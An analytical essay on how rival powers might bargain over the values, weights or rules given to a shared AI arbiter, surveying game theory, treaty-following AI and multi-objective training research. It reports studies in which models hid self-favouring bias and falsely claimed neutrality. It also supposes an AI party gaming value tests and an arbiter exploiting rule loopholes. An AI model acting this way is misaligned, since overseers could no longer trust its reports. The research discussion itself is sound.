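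The theorem applies only when the uncertainty is wide enough. If both parties knew that neither fallback could exceed 0.50, an equal division would always be acceptable, and nobody would need to report anything. Founders may therefore do better with a crude division that both sides would accept across the whole plausible range of fallbacks than with an exact one calculated from what each side claims.

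### Could the parties inspect each other's values?

Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle exists because preferences are private. A government can't directly inspect the preferences of a rival's head of state, but an AI party has weights and records that others might examine. If inspection worked perfectly, the parties could bargain as Nash assumed, with full knowledge of each other's preferences.

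Current language models do not always disclose how their values influence their answers. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, tested whether models' own values affect the information they give. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to disclose this influence. On an estimation task, Claude models falsely claimed in their written reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values biased their answers.

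These results suggest that a rival should not rely on what a model reports about its own values. Indirect tests look more promising, because the researchers detected the bias by changing the company's name and comparing the answers. Negotiators could similarly give an AI party thousands of paired gambles and work out how cautious it is. But an AI party that recognized the test could choose its answers to appear more willing to take risks, and measuring the exact curve of a utility function is much harder than detecting a bias.

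Even perfect inspection would leave a loophole. B could build an AI negotiator that really does have linear utility instead of lying about its caution. Inspectors would find no deception, and B would get its 0.42. DiGiovanni counts this sort of change to an agent's values as a form of commitment. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine B's own interests as well as its AI's, and a government's interests are much harder to see.

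Hidden military strength raises a related problem, because showing a secret weapon to a rival may destroy its value. B could promise A a larger share if a trusted check confirmed that A has the weapon. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), think that commitments to disclose private information under certain conditions could extend their results to parties who have secrets. But A reveals that it has something to hide by asking for the check, and both sides must trust whoever carries it out.

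### Commitments before the talks

AI parties might also commit to a bargaining procedure before negotiating. In DiGiovanni's model, these procedures, which he calls programs, can respond to each other. One agent's program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight over any disagreement.

Before the programs are final, an agent can try to improve its position in several ways. It can commit to part of a program, for example by handing its remaining decisions to a successor. It can spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other side's commitments. An agent might close a channel to show that its rival could not influence it with an early, aggressive commitment, but this is dangerous because the rival may be doing the same.

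DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes how locking in demands can prevent a deal. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's, which leaves the successors with no deal they can both accept.

Even parties that know the risk are strongly tempted to lock in a demand. Suppose A can lock in a demand for 0.65 and B a demand for 0.49, and that they will otherwise split the resource 0.58 to 0.42. If B has not locked in, A gains 0.07 by doing so, since B's best response is then to take 0.35. If B has locked in too, A loses only 0.03, because it gets its fallback of 0.48 instead of accepting 0.51. A therefore does better on average by locking in unless it thinks B is more than 70% likely to have done so already. The same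 is true of B. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to have locked in, both lock in and they go to war.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information. It includes only two agents at a time, so it does not account for reputation, which might restrain a party that expects to bargain with others later. It also omits the choices of the AIs' developers, who could, for instance, write a norm of impartial bargaining into a model spec that others can audit.

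A party could instead discourage greedy demands without refusing every unequal offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed rejecting an unfair demand just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose B thinks A's fair share is 0.58, a gain of 0.10 over A's fallback, but A demands 0.60, a gain of 0.12. If B accepts with a probability slightly below 0.10/0.12, or about 83%, A expects to gain slightly less than 0.10. A then has no reason to exaggerate, and an honest disagreement about fairness still usually ends in a deal. But about one time in six it ends in a fight, which is a dangerous rate if the parties are nuclear powers.

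### Solutions that resist threats

The most direct remedy is to ignore any fallback that a party created only as a threat. Armstrong thinks threats and offers differ in how they compare with the default, which is what would happen anyway. A credible threat makes the default worse, while a credible offer improves on it. The default is clear for two traders, who can each go home with their own goods, but not for two armed states. A state may use a missile to deter an attack, win a war and extract concessions, but it will say the missile is for deterrence. Founders could measure fallbacks from the forces that existed on some date before anyone proposed an arbiter, though a party that saw the talks coming could arm before that date.

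The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, looked for "kinder" fallbacks that depend less on threats, and presented the question as open. Diffractor later proposed the **ROSE value** (random-order surplus extraction), which goes further. One party moves first and gives the other just enough to cooperate, leaving it no worse off than if it had served its own interests. The second party then claims whatever gains remain. Each party's ROSE value is its average result over the possible orders.

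Suppose B alone decides what to do with a river it shares with A, and A can pay B to choose differently. A dam is worth 5 to B and 0 to A. A canal is worth 3 to B and 6 to A, the highest total. B could also poison the river, which is worth 4 to B and −20 to A. If the parties treat poisoning as the fallback and split the gains from avoiding it, as in Nash's model of threats, B gets 16.5 and A gets −7.5. Under the ROSE value, B builds the canal and A pays it 2, so B gets 5, which it could have had by pursuing its own interests, and A gets 4. The option to poison the river doesn't affect this result because B would never have chosen it for its own sake.

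The protection works against a threat to destroy value whatever the victim does, but less well against a threat to ruin every option except the one that suits the threatener. Such threats still help the threatener, but only in proportion to what it gains, not to the damage it could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE outcomes, and the parties would have to bargain over which to use.

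The protection also disappears in the fight between A and B. When the parties bargain over a fixed resource, the ROSE rule starts from the most each could demand without pushing the other below its fallback, and both concede the same amount from there. The maximums are 0.68 for A and 0.52 for B, so each concedes 0.10, which gives the same result as Nash's solution. If B prepares to wreck ports and power stations, the maximums become 0.73 and 0.62, and B gets 0.445, again the same as under Nash's solution. The rule excludes only the part of a threat that makes conflict worse than getting no share. If both fallbacks were 0 and B's threat lowered them to −0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, B would get 0.70 under Nash's solution but only 0.50 under the ROSE rule.

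Armstrong's **mutual worth solution** accounts for power but not threats. It sets each party's utility at 0 for the default and 1 for complete control over the other's decisions, then maximizes the unweighted sum. This rescaling shrinks the slug's utility, because the slug would gain enormously from controlling the republic, and magnifies the republic's, because the republic would gain only a leaf from controlling the slug. The republic therefore dominates, as expected given its power.

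The rule breaks down when the parties are closer to equal. In the fight between A and B, total control is worth 0.52 more than the fallback to A and 0.68 more to B, so A's utility gets the larger multiplier. Since both utilities are linear, A takes everything, and B would rather fight. Commenters on Armstrong's post found the same flaw. One pointed out that if Alice owns slightly more than Carol, she should refuse a gift that enriches them both but leaves Carol slightly ahead, because Carol would then take everything. Armstrong replied that parties who don't know whom they will meet gain more on average than they lose. He accepted that a party that knows its opponent might prefer a different solution, and two rival powers know each other well. His rule also takes the default as given, so a threat that moved B's fallback just above A's would win B the whole resource.

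### Making failed talks less destructive

DiGiovanni informally defines a **safe Pareto improvement** as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. It leaves the threats and demands in place but is meant to reduce the harm they do. It does not require the parties to agree on what is fair.

One version replaces war with a simulation or a lottery. A and B bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they award the resource to A with the probability that A would have won the war. A then has a 60% chance of the whole resource instead of a 60% chance of the 0.8 left after a war. Its expected share after a failed negotiation rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and B's rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

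Another version gives an AI a **surrogate goal**, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. An AI that protects a city might also be designed to care about preserving a worthless monument. An enemy seeking concessions would then threaten the monument instead, and nobody would die if it carried out the threat. The AI must concede no more than it would have for the city, because otherwise its owner has made it easier to exploit.

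A party may demand more when failing to agree would hurt it less. DiGiovanni proposes that each side join only if the other would make the same demands regardless of whether its rival joins. But a party can meet this condition and still demand more than it otherwise would. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its rival joins, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the rule must also exclude this.

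The parties may also fail to choose the same improvement. A might insist on a lottery that follows the odds of victory while B insists on even odds, which is the original dispute in another form. Macé and colleagues show that agents can avoid the worst consequences of such a disagreement without agreeing on a particular settlement. Each agent has its own reasons to adopt a strategy that guarantees every agent at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. This result requires that agents can fully verify each other's strategies, that they commit independently, and that none expects the others to bargain harder in response.

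This would be valuable to two powers that could annihilate each other, since either would rather give in to any demand than be destroyed. It does not help A and B, because each prefers fighting to its worst possible deal, which is getting no share at all. A lottery in place of the war would help them, but the theorem does not guarantee that they would agree on one.

Developers could close off these options by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to reach a human. Rivals would have to be sure that an AI could not use this exception to rewrite its other goals.

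## Could the parties agree on rules without agreeing on values?

Weights, utility scales and honest reports of risk tolerance matter because the arbiter would pursue the founders' values. Founders could avoid many of the problems these raise with a **rule-based agreement**, which sets out what the arbiter must do, forbid or allocate without giving it any of their values to maximize. They would still have to bargain over the rules, but they could sign without agreeing on what a good future looks like or telling each other what they want most.

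### Why rules may be easier to accept

One economic argument for rules compares sharing a world with powerful AIs to choosing a country to retire to. People choosing a country ask whether their savings would be safe there and what those savings would buy, but they rarely study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Likewise, people have little reason to care what the AIs want, as long as the AIs respect property and get what they want by trading. People would be safest if the AIs relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, since the AIs would then have their own reasons to uphold it.

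The same reasoning applies to rival founders. A need not approve of B's aims if B can pursue them only with its own share. The argument assumes that the arbiter can enforce the law against the strongest player. It also works badly for parties that care about what others do with their shares. Tomasik's animal welfarists want to end suffering in wild ecosystems, so a rule that gave the ecologists half the land would leave the welfarists unhappy about that half, however well the arbiter enforced it.

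Rivals can also support the same rule for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an **incompletely theorized agreement**. People can all vote for a law protecting endangered species, some because they feel an obligation to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. One of his examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and they had no evidence linking small changes in sentences to crime rates. So they set both approaches aside and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had been giving.

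Sunstein argues that such agreements also make losing easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world." Their own theory may still prevail later. That would matter to a government that has to live under an arbiter for a long time.

He distinguishes this from agreement on an abstract principle, where people often still disagree about cases. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Founders who told their arbiter to make everyone flourish would have agreed only on an abstract principle, and the arbiter would settle all their disputes about what flourishing means.

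Mongin's warning about spurious unanimity does not apply to an incompletely theorized agreement when the parties' reasons can all be sound at once. The supporters of the species law meet this condition. The people in Mongin's example do not, because they want the same bridge out of contradictory expectations about what it will do. Founders could use this condition as a test. If A and B both accept a limit on missiles because they dislike the cost of an arms race, the agreement is sound. If each accepts it because it expects the limit to cripple the other, one of them is wrong and will want to leave.

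Rules have practical advantages too. A rule can be narrow, so founders can sign a ban on one weapon while they disagree about everything else. Breaches are also easier to spot. Anyone can measure whether B still holds 42% of a resource, but to tell whether an arbiter is maximizing a weighted sum, B would need to know both parties' utilities and every option the arbiter rejected. Once the rule is in force, nobody gains by misreporting preferences to the arbiter. B's hidden caution could still hurt it during the negotiations, but it would not keep hurting B in every later decision.

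### An arbiter bound to a treaty

In *AI 2027*, the alternative to a compromise between values is an AI that must always obey a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, work out how something similar might operate. They extend a proposal for "law-following AI" by Cullen O'Keefe and others, in which AI agents serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they breached a designated treaty. Before acting, it might go through these steps:

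1. It looks for ways in which its goal or plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty sets up.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the parties have agreed to accept.

Such an agent could handle much longer treaties than human officials can. The parties could write separate obligations for individual military bases, data centers or undersea cables, and include rules that take effect only if somebody invents a particular technology. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a longer treaty has more room for contradictions, and that governments may lack the time or the will to negotiate one.

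Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine each state running its own treaty-following agents, while the founders of an arbiter would bind one shared system. With separate agents, each side's AI may choose whichever defensible reading of the treaty suits its own government. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests entirely. If a treaty limited military computing, one state's agents might classify a dual-use data center as civilian while the other's classified it as military. A shared arbiter would give one answer, but a mistaken or biased answer would bind both sides.

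Models' legal skill seems to be a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of knowing how they reached their conclusions. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students, and the judges gave them average to superior marks, although they found the legal analysis weaker than the organization. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had instead relied on a general search that included unsuitable sources, such as reports by nonprofits. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states might settle for testing the agents until both sides accept their conclusions, even if nobody can confirm the reasoning.

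*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field that includes treaty-following. Kolt and colleagues propose law as a minimum standard for AI behavior, combined with other alignment methods. They favor law mainly for its legitimacy, since democracies make laws through public and accountable processes, while companies write most AI specifications themselves. Designers would have to choose whose law the AI follows and how it interprets that law. Neither of two rival powers would let the other's domestic law govern the arbiter, so they would have to agree on a separate text. If the two governments negotiated that text in secret, it would lose much of the legitimacy that Kolt and colleagues value.

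### An arbiter that only guards a division

A simpler rule would fix who owns what and let the owners decide how to use it. The arbiter would stop theft and attack, enforce contracts and otherwise not intervene. Forethought's nightwatchman is close to this design, though it would also enforce a few prohibitions.

Sunstein gives a general reason to prefer such rules, which is that they require less foresight from their writers because people can adjust when circumstances change. He contrasts **privately adaptable rules**, which assign rights and let people trade them, with rules that dictate an outcome. Most contract law is adaptable because it supplies default terms that the parties can replace, whereas regulations that prescribe a particular technology for every new car are not.

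An arbiter of this kind also works without a theory of what A and B want, but it requires a complete list of everything that can be owned. The founders might divide every mine and factory and leave out asteroids, or copies of an AI that did not exist when they signed.

### Parallel systems instead of an arbiter

The parties could also share the technology without handing power to a common system. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging leading laboratories from both countries and funding the merged lab until it is the best in the world. The lab would train one base model and produce two versions, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power used to run models roughly equally, because a country with the same model but 10,000 times less computing power could run far fewer copies.

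They argue that a simple promise to share models would fail because either side could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. A joint lab removes much of the reason to cheat as long as it stays ahead of everyone else. They find disarmament less attractive because AI has such large civilian benefits that neither country would want to give it up.

The plan lets each country keep its own values, but it still sets how much each one gets. If A and B were fighting over computing power, an equal split would give A 0.50, barely above its fallback of 0.48. If A were slightly stronger, it would refuse. The plan also has no enforcer. Goldstein and Salib rely on the balance of power to keep the peace, so two equally capable AIs could still fight. A hidden flaw in the base model would also end up in both versions. If both countries also made their versions follow the same treaty,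 the result would be close to what Maas and Olasunkanmi describe.

### One invention under two arbiters

Suppose A and B divide a resource 58 to 42, and each unit of it yields one unit of goods. Both have logarithmic utility, so maximizing the sum of their utilities, weighted 0.58 and 0.42, gives each party a share equal to its weight. On the first day, the parties therefore get the same shares whether the arbiter maximizes that sum or enforces the 58 to 42 division as a rule.

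Ten years later, A invents a process that doubles the yield of the resource. The treaty doesn't mention it.

The value-maximizing arbiter has everyone use the process, which raises total output from 1 to 2, and divides the goods 58 to 42. The rule-bound arbiter does nothing because A has broken no rule. A then produces 1.16 from its own share, and B still produces 0.42. If the rules allow leasing, A can also work B's share and pay rent, which adds 0.42 to total output. The leasing figures in the table are based on an equal split of this gain. The last row is based on a different treaty, one that forbids any unlisted technology until both parties consent, and on an equal split of the whole gain of 1.

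| Arrangement after the invention | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter maximizes the weighted sum | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Arbiter guards the division, no leasing | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| Arbiter guards the division, leasing allowed | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| New technology needs both parties' consent | 1.08 | 0.92 |

With the value-maximizing arbiter, the benefits of A's work may go to its rival. A would get 1.16 whether it shared the process or secretly used it only on its own land, so even a slight disadvantage to sharing would give A a reason to keep the process secret. B does well here only because of the shape of the utility functions. If both had linear utility, the same weights would give all the goods to A.

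With the rule-bound arbiter, B risks falling behind A. B is no poorer than before, but without leasing, A produces nearly three times as much as B, up from about 1.4 times. This gap may not matter while the arbiter can protect B's share, but it would matter a great deal if A could use its new output to build a weapon the treaty does not list and attack the arbiter with it.

### Bargaining over the clauses

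Parties that agree on rules still have to bargain over gains. Sunstein himself stresses that every rule allocates rights and that no government can avoid allocating them. In the example, changing the treaty from "whatever is not forbidden is allowed" to "new technology needs consent" moves 0.29 from A to B. Delegates who understood this would fight over the clause as hard as they would over a party weight.

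The stakes are lower if nobody knows who will make the next discovery. Suppose leasing is allowed and each party is equally likely to invent the process. If new technology needs no consent, A gets 1.12 on average and B gets 0.88. If it needs consent, they get 1.08 and 0.92 whoever invents it, so the consent clause now moves only 0.04 from A to B. The parties might agree on it fairly easily if they settle it early. If A already has the better laboratories, both sides will know whom the clause favors.

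Rules also give negotiators something concrete to trade. B could accept free use of new technology in return for a larger share of the resource, and neither party would have to put its values on a common scale. The conflict over gains would remain, but the parties would avoid arguing over normalization, which helps rivals who distrust each other's reports.

### Filling the gaps

The more serious objection is that no treaty can cover everything. New technology also makes rules obsolete. Sunstein points out that American rules for television assumed three networks and made little sense once cable arrived. When the treaty doesn't settle a case, the arbiter has to decide what its rules were for, and this may bring back the values the founders had left out.

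The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in context and in light of its "object and purpose." Maas and Olasunkanmi think an AI needs to know the purpose too, because an AI that knew only the specific prohibitions could find ways around them. If a treaty banned ten named weapons, the AI could permit an eleventh that was just as dangerous. But sometimes two readings serve the purpose equally well and one is much better for A.

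An arbiter could avoid interpreting the rules' purposes by reading the text literally. Sunstein thinks this is possible but expects bad results in at least a few cases. For example, a strict speed limit would apply to an ambulance carrying a dying patient. The founders could reduce this problem by adding a default for unlisted cases, but the default would favor somebody, as the consent clause does.

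The arbiter can consult the narrow purpose of each rule instead of the parties' deepest values. Sunstein describes a court that had to decide whether a law against selling babies also banned paid surrogacy. The majority found differences between the two practices that might matter. A surrogate's child would not exist without the arrangement, and selling a child already born puts particular pressure on poor parents. Lawmakers had made no considered decision about surrogacy, so the court left it legal. To reach that result, the court needed some idea of why the law banned baby-selling, but no general theory of the family.

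An arbiter could treat A's new weapon the same way, by asking whether, like the listed weapons, it poses a threat of surprise attack. This method limits the role of values but doesn't guarantee an answer. The dissenting judges also reasoned by comparison and found surrogacy just as dangerous as selling a baby.

The parties could leave such cases to people. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal whose rulings the AI would have to follow, much as the law of the sea has its own court. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, which would show the founders where they disagreed before anything was at stake. Relying on people makes the arbiter slower, and a tribunal that drifted too far from the parties' intentions might lead them to leave the treaty. But both sides would have someone to appeal to, and the tribunal could revise its rulings later without anyone retraining the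 arbiter.

Parties might also try to corrupt the evidence. The Vienna Convention tells interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty since signing it, so a government could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably to influence chatbots. They suggest that treaty-following agents could rely only on authenticated records, which seems like a minimum requirement for an arbiter.

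### Trades that a rule would block

A fixed rule can also rule out outcomes that both parties would prefer. In the earlier example of an island and a strait, a rule that splits every territory in half gives each party 5, but each would get 9 if A took the island and B took the strait.

If the rule lets the parties trade their halves, they can reach the same result themselves. The leasing clause allows this for the new process, while a clause requiring each party to work its own land would waste 0.42 units of goods. This is a strong reason to have an arbiter protect tradable rights instead of prescribing outcomes.

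Trading will not recover all the lost value. A party that hides how much it wants the strait may hold out too long and lose the deal, a problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. The parties might also refuse to trade military assets at any price. A value-maximizing arbiter would not need their consent to each exchange, but it would need an accurate account of their values. Founders are therefore choosing between waste from failed trades and waste from inaccurate reports, and rules become more attractive the less accurate they expect their rivals' reports to be.

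### Rules around a weighted objective

Founders could give the arbiter both a weighted objective and rules it may never break while pursuing that objective. The rules might protect each party's territory, forbid any weapon that could defeat the arbiter, and guarantee a minimum income. The objective would govern everything else. This fits Kolt and colleagues' view that law should be a lower bound and work alongside other methods.

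The limit, like any guaranteed minimum, may determine the result. If both parties had linear utility, guaranteeing each at least what it had before A's invention would leave B with exactly 0.42 and A with 1.58.

This combination also gives the arbiter a reason to look for loopholes. If the rules forbid a transfer to A that would raise the weighted sum, a slightly different transfer that the rules don't cover may raise it almost as much. An arbiter whose only objective is to enforce the treaty has no such reason. Founders who want a weighted objective should therefore make the rules broad and have the arbiter treat doubtful cases as forbidden until both parties approve.

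### Rules as shortcuts to a bargain

Another hybrid treats a rule as a quick estimate of what the parties would agree to if they had time to negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI in general. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all accept under fair conditions. Working out those terms takes time and computing power, so the AI chooses among methods that differ in accuracy and in the resources they use. It can ask the people involved, simulate a negotiation, apply weights agreed in advance, or follow a rule.

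They suggest using the Nash product to measure how good an agreement is. The AI would choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. It should follow a rule where one fits the case, because simulating a bargain would gain little, but simulate the bargain in an unusual case with high stakes. For the island and the strait, with fallbacks of 0, the halving rule gives a product of 5 × 5 = 25 and the better division gives 9 × 9 = 81. If the simulation found that division, it would be worth running at any penalty below 56.

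Subtracting the cost brings back the problem of scales. If B reported its utilities in units ten times smaller, every product would be ten times larger while the cost stayed the same, so the arbiter would set rules aside more often. Nash's solution avoids this because it only compares products with each other. Founders would need to fix the units, or limit the time spent on each case instead of subtracting a cost.

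Levine and colleagues tested the approach by giving language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, half easy and half hard. In a typical hard case, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file without permission when its owner, a research collaborator, cannot be reached. Breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first fell in between, usually following rules in easy cases and more often simulating a negotiation in hard ones.

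The result shows that models can switch methods when prompted, but it is weaker evidence that simulated bargaining gives the right answer. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers by the contractualist standard that the negotiation prompt asked models to apply. The hard cases were also ones in which the protected person would plausibly consent, whereas rival states would often dispute whether a party would consent.

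A rule that the arbiter may drop whenever it predicts consent gives B much less security than a fixed rule, because B would have to trust the arbiter's picture of B's own values, and A would have a reason to influence that picture. Levine and colleagues give a safer example, in which a town has a 10 p.m. limit on noise but every neighbor has actually agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. An arbiter could use simulated bargaining to find exceptions worth proposing, then ask both parties before making one. If an emergency left no time to ask, it would have to follow the rule as written, unless the founders had agreed beforehand which rules it could break.

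## Can agreed weights be trained into an AI model and checked?

An inspector could find the line in a conventional program that sets A's weight to 0.6. The small FrozenLake agent was similar, since it computed its plan directly from both parties' goals. A modern AI model learns its behavior in training, and none of its billions of numbers is A's weight. Engineers can use the agreed weights in training, but the parties then have to find out what the model learned.

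Nobody has tried to train weights agreed between rivals into a model and then check them. The nearest evidence comes from models trained on several objectives at once, mostly small models with simple objectives such as correctness and brevity. In those experiments, the weights often poorly predicted which objectives the models improved on.

### From two sets of preferences to one model

If A and B had agreed on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the usual method would go roughly like this:

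1. Each party compares many pairs of answers and marks the one it prefers. From each party's choices, engineers train a separate **reward model**, which scores any new answer by how much that party would probably like it.
2. The main model writes several answers to a prompt, and both reward models score each one.
3. The training program multiplies A's score by 0.6 and B's by 0.4, then adds them.
4. The program adjusts the main model slightly so that answers with above-average totals become more likely. It then repeats the process with new prompts.

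The third step brings back the problem of scales, so engineers would first have to normalize the two reward models' scores.

The fourth step is less obvious. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) prove that a small update improves an objective if, among the answers the model currently gives, those with higher totals also tend to score higher on that objective, and worsens it if they tend to score lower. Suppose the model chooses between an answer that suits only A and one that suits only B, with totals of 0.6 and 0.4. Every update makes A's answer more likely, until the model almost never gives B's.

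### When one objective crowds out another

Lu and Jiang trained language models on math problems with three equally weighted objectives: a correct answer, clear steps and brevity. When they trained one small model for correctness alone, it ended up solving 54% of the test problems. When they trained it on all three, its accuracy peaked at about 50% and then fell to 36%, while its answers shrank to less than a quarter of the length. Although correctness had a third of the weight throughout, training came to favor the objectives that were easier to satisfy.

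Lu and Jiang call this **cross-objective interference**. They tested nine established ways of combining objectives and one of their own on three small models, and found interference in 19 of 30 runs, 18 of them on two Qwen2.5 models. On the third model, a newer Qwen3, most methods improved all three objectives. If an arbiter behaved similarly, the same weights could serve B well in one base model and badly in another, so the parties would have to bargain over the base model too.

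A party that was losing ground might demand more weight. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, automatically raises an objective's weight when that objective seems to be benefiting too little from the updates. On the math problems, it raised correctness to 74% of the total weight, and final accuracy rose from 36% to 44%. In a summarization test with equal weights, the model learned to write summaries of about four tokens (words or parts of words), and its score for covering the important content fell from 0.24 to 0.05. COVER raised that objective's share of the weight from a third to about two-thirds, but the score still ended at 0.05.

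In a test of instruction-following, a modest change in weight had a large effect. One objective rewarded longer answers as a crude measure of helpfulness. Raising its weight from 0.33 to 0.45 increased its score from 0.72 to 0.95, but a further increase to 0.55 added only 0.04.

The parties would also have to agree on when to stop training. In the math runs, a party that cared about correctness would have wanted to stop when correctness was near its peak, while one that cared about brevity would have gained from continuing. If a treaty fixed the weights but let the engineers choose when to stop, the engineers would partly decide how much each party gained.

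### Recomputing the weights at every step

Nash-style training methods replace fixed weights with a small bargain between the objectives at each update. The best known is Nash-MTL, which Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts from each objective's **gradient**, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise that objective fastest. Among all updates of a given size, it chooses the one that maximizes the product of the objectives' gains, measured against the fallback of leaving the model unchanged.

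As in any Nash bargain, each objective's weight is 1 divided by its gain. The gains depend on the update, which depends on the weights, so the program has to solve for all of them together.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. A's gradient is (3, 0) and B's is (−0.6, 0.8), so A and B disagree about which way to move the first parameter. Multiplying each parameter's change by the matching entry in a party's gradient and adding the results gives that party's gain from an update.

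- With equal weights of 1, the update is the sum of the gradients, (2.4, 0.8). A gains 7.2 and B loses 0.8.
- Nash's rule gives A a weight of 0.53 and B a weight of 1.58. The update is (0.63, 1.26), so A gains 1.90 and B gains 0.63.

The program would apply a small fraction of either update. As with Nash's solution, rescaling a party's scores would not change the update, and founders could give the parties unequal bargaining power.

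The method still does not implement the founders' bargain, because its fallback is the current model rather than the fight the parties would have without a deal. It also applies Nash's solution to one small update at a time, and that solution can give different results when the parties settle disputes separately rather than together. The guarantee that everyone gains holds only for a very small update, and only on the sample of prompts used to calculate the gradients.

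In Lu and Jiang's experiments, Nash-MTL did not reliably prevent interference. On both Qwen2.5 models, its accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak, though all three objectives improved on the Qwen3 model. On the instruction-following test, its helpfulness score averaged 0.63, compared with 0.72 for equal fixed weights. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.31, about ten times as large as with fixed weights. If an arbiter's training varied that much, a party's share could depend on which run the founders used.

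### What happens when a model trains its successors

An arbiter meant to last would probably need retraining, perhaps on its own earlier output. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study this kind of loop in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. In each round, the model generates a pool of candidates. A random draw then picks the party whose preferences will be used to judge them, and each party's chance of being picked equals its weight. One candidate is then selected, with a higher chance for those that party prefers. After many selections, the selected candidates become the training data for the next model.

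When the parties' preferences are far apart, the model's output approaches a mixture that matches the weights. Falahati and colleagues prove that this mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, but only among mixtures of the two parties' favorite kinds of output, and only when each party's fallback is the other getting its way completely.

The match gets worse as the preferences get closer. In the simplest version of their model, each party is equally happy with everything in its own favorite region and likes everything in the other's region less, by the same gap. A gap of 1 makes a candidate from the party's own region about 2.7 times as likely to win as one from the other's. Working through their formula gives these long-run shares:

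| Gap in each party's reward | A's share with a weight of 0.60 | A's share with a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 61% | 78% |
| 2 | 63% | 83% |
| 1 | 72% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 100% |

When the gap is small, each party's turns as judge do little harm to the other's region, so the region favored more often keeps growing. A party with a quarter of the weight can lose its region entirely. A party can also gain by exaggerating its gap. If both gaps are really 1 and the weights are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, B gets 28% by reporting its true gap and 63% by claiming a gap of 5. The result is called a Nash solution, but the procedure lacks the protection against changes of scale that Nash's own rule provides.

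An experiment with an image generator suggests that minority preferences can lose nearly all influence in practice. The experiment used two preferences, each favoring one category of image. The output stayed varied at equal weights, but when one preference had a weight of 0.3, the reported diversity score was so low that a single category must have made up more than 99% of the images.

Falahati and colleagues also tested a simple model that places points on a plane. Each party has a favorite point and prefers points closer to it. When the two favorites were more than about 2 units apart, the model kept producing points near both. When they were closer, it converged on a compromise between them.

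They treat the lasting mixture as a success because it preserves diversity, but an arbiter's founders might disagree. In the main version of the test, the two parties' favorite points are (2, 2) and (8, 8), and each party's reward is minus the squared distance from its favorite. An even mixture of the two favorites gives each party an average reward of −36, while the midpoint gives each −18. Both parties would prefer the midpoint, so the mixture is not Pareto optimal.

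### Training for equal fractions of the possible gain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has also become a training objective. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies it to groups of people who must share one prediction model. Each group's fallback is a crude baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and its best case is a model built only for that group. Each group gets some fraction of the possible improvement between the two, and training maximizes the smallest of these fractions.

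In one example, the model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Using age can improve predictions over the baseline about ten times as much for the non-white workers as for the white workers. A standard method minimizes the largest shortfall from a group's best case. It gives the non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement, but makes predictions for the white workers worse than the baseline, by 74% of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues' method gives each group 57% of its possible improvement.

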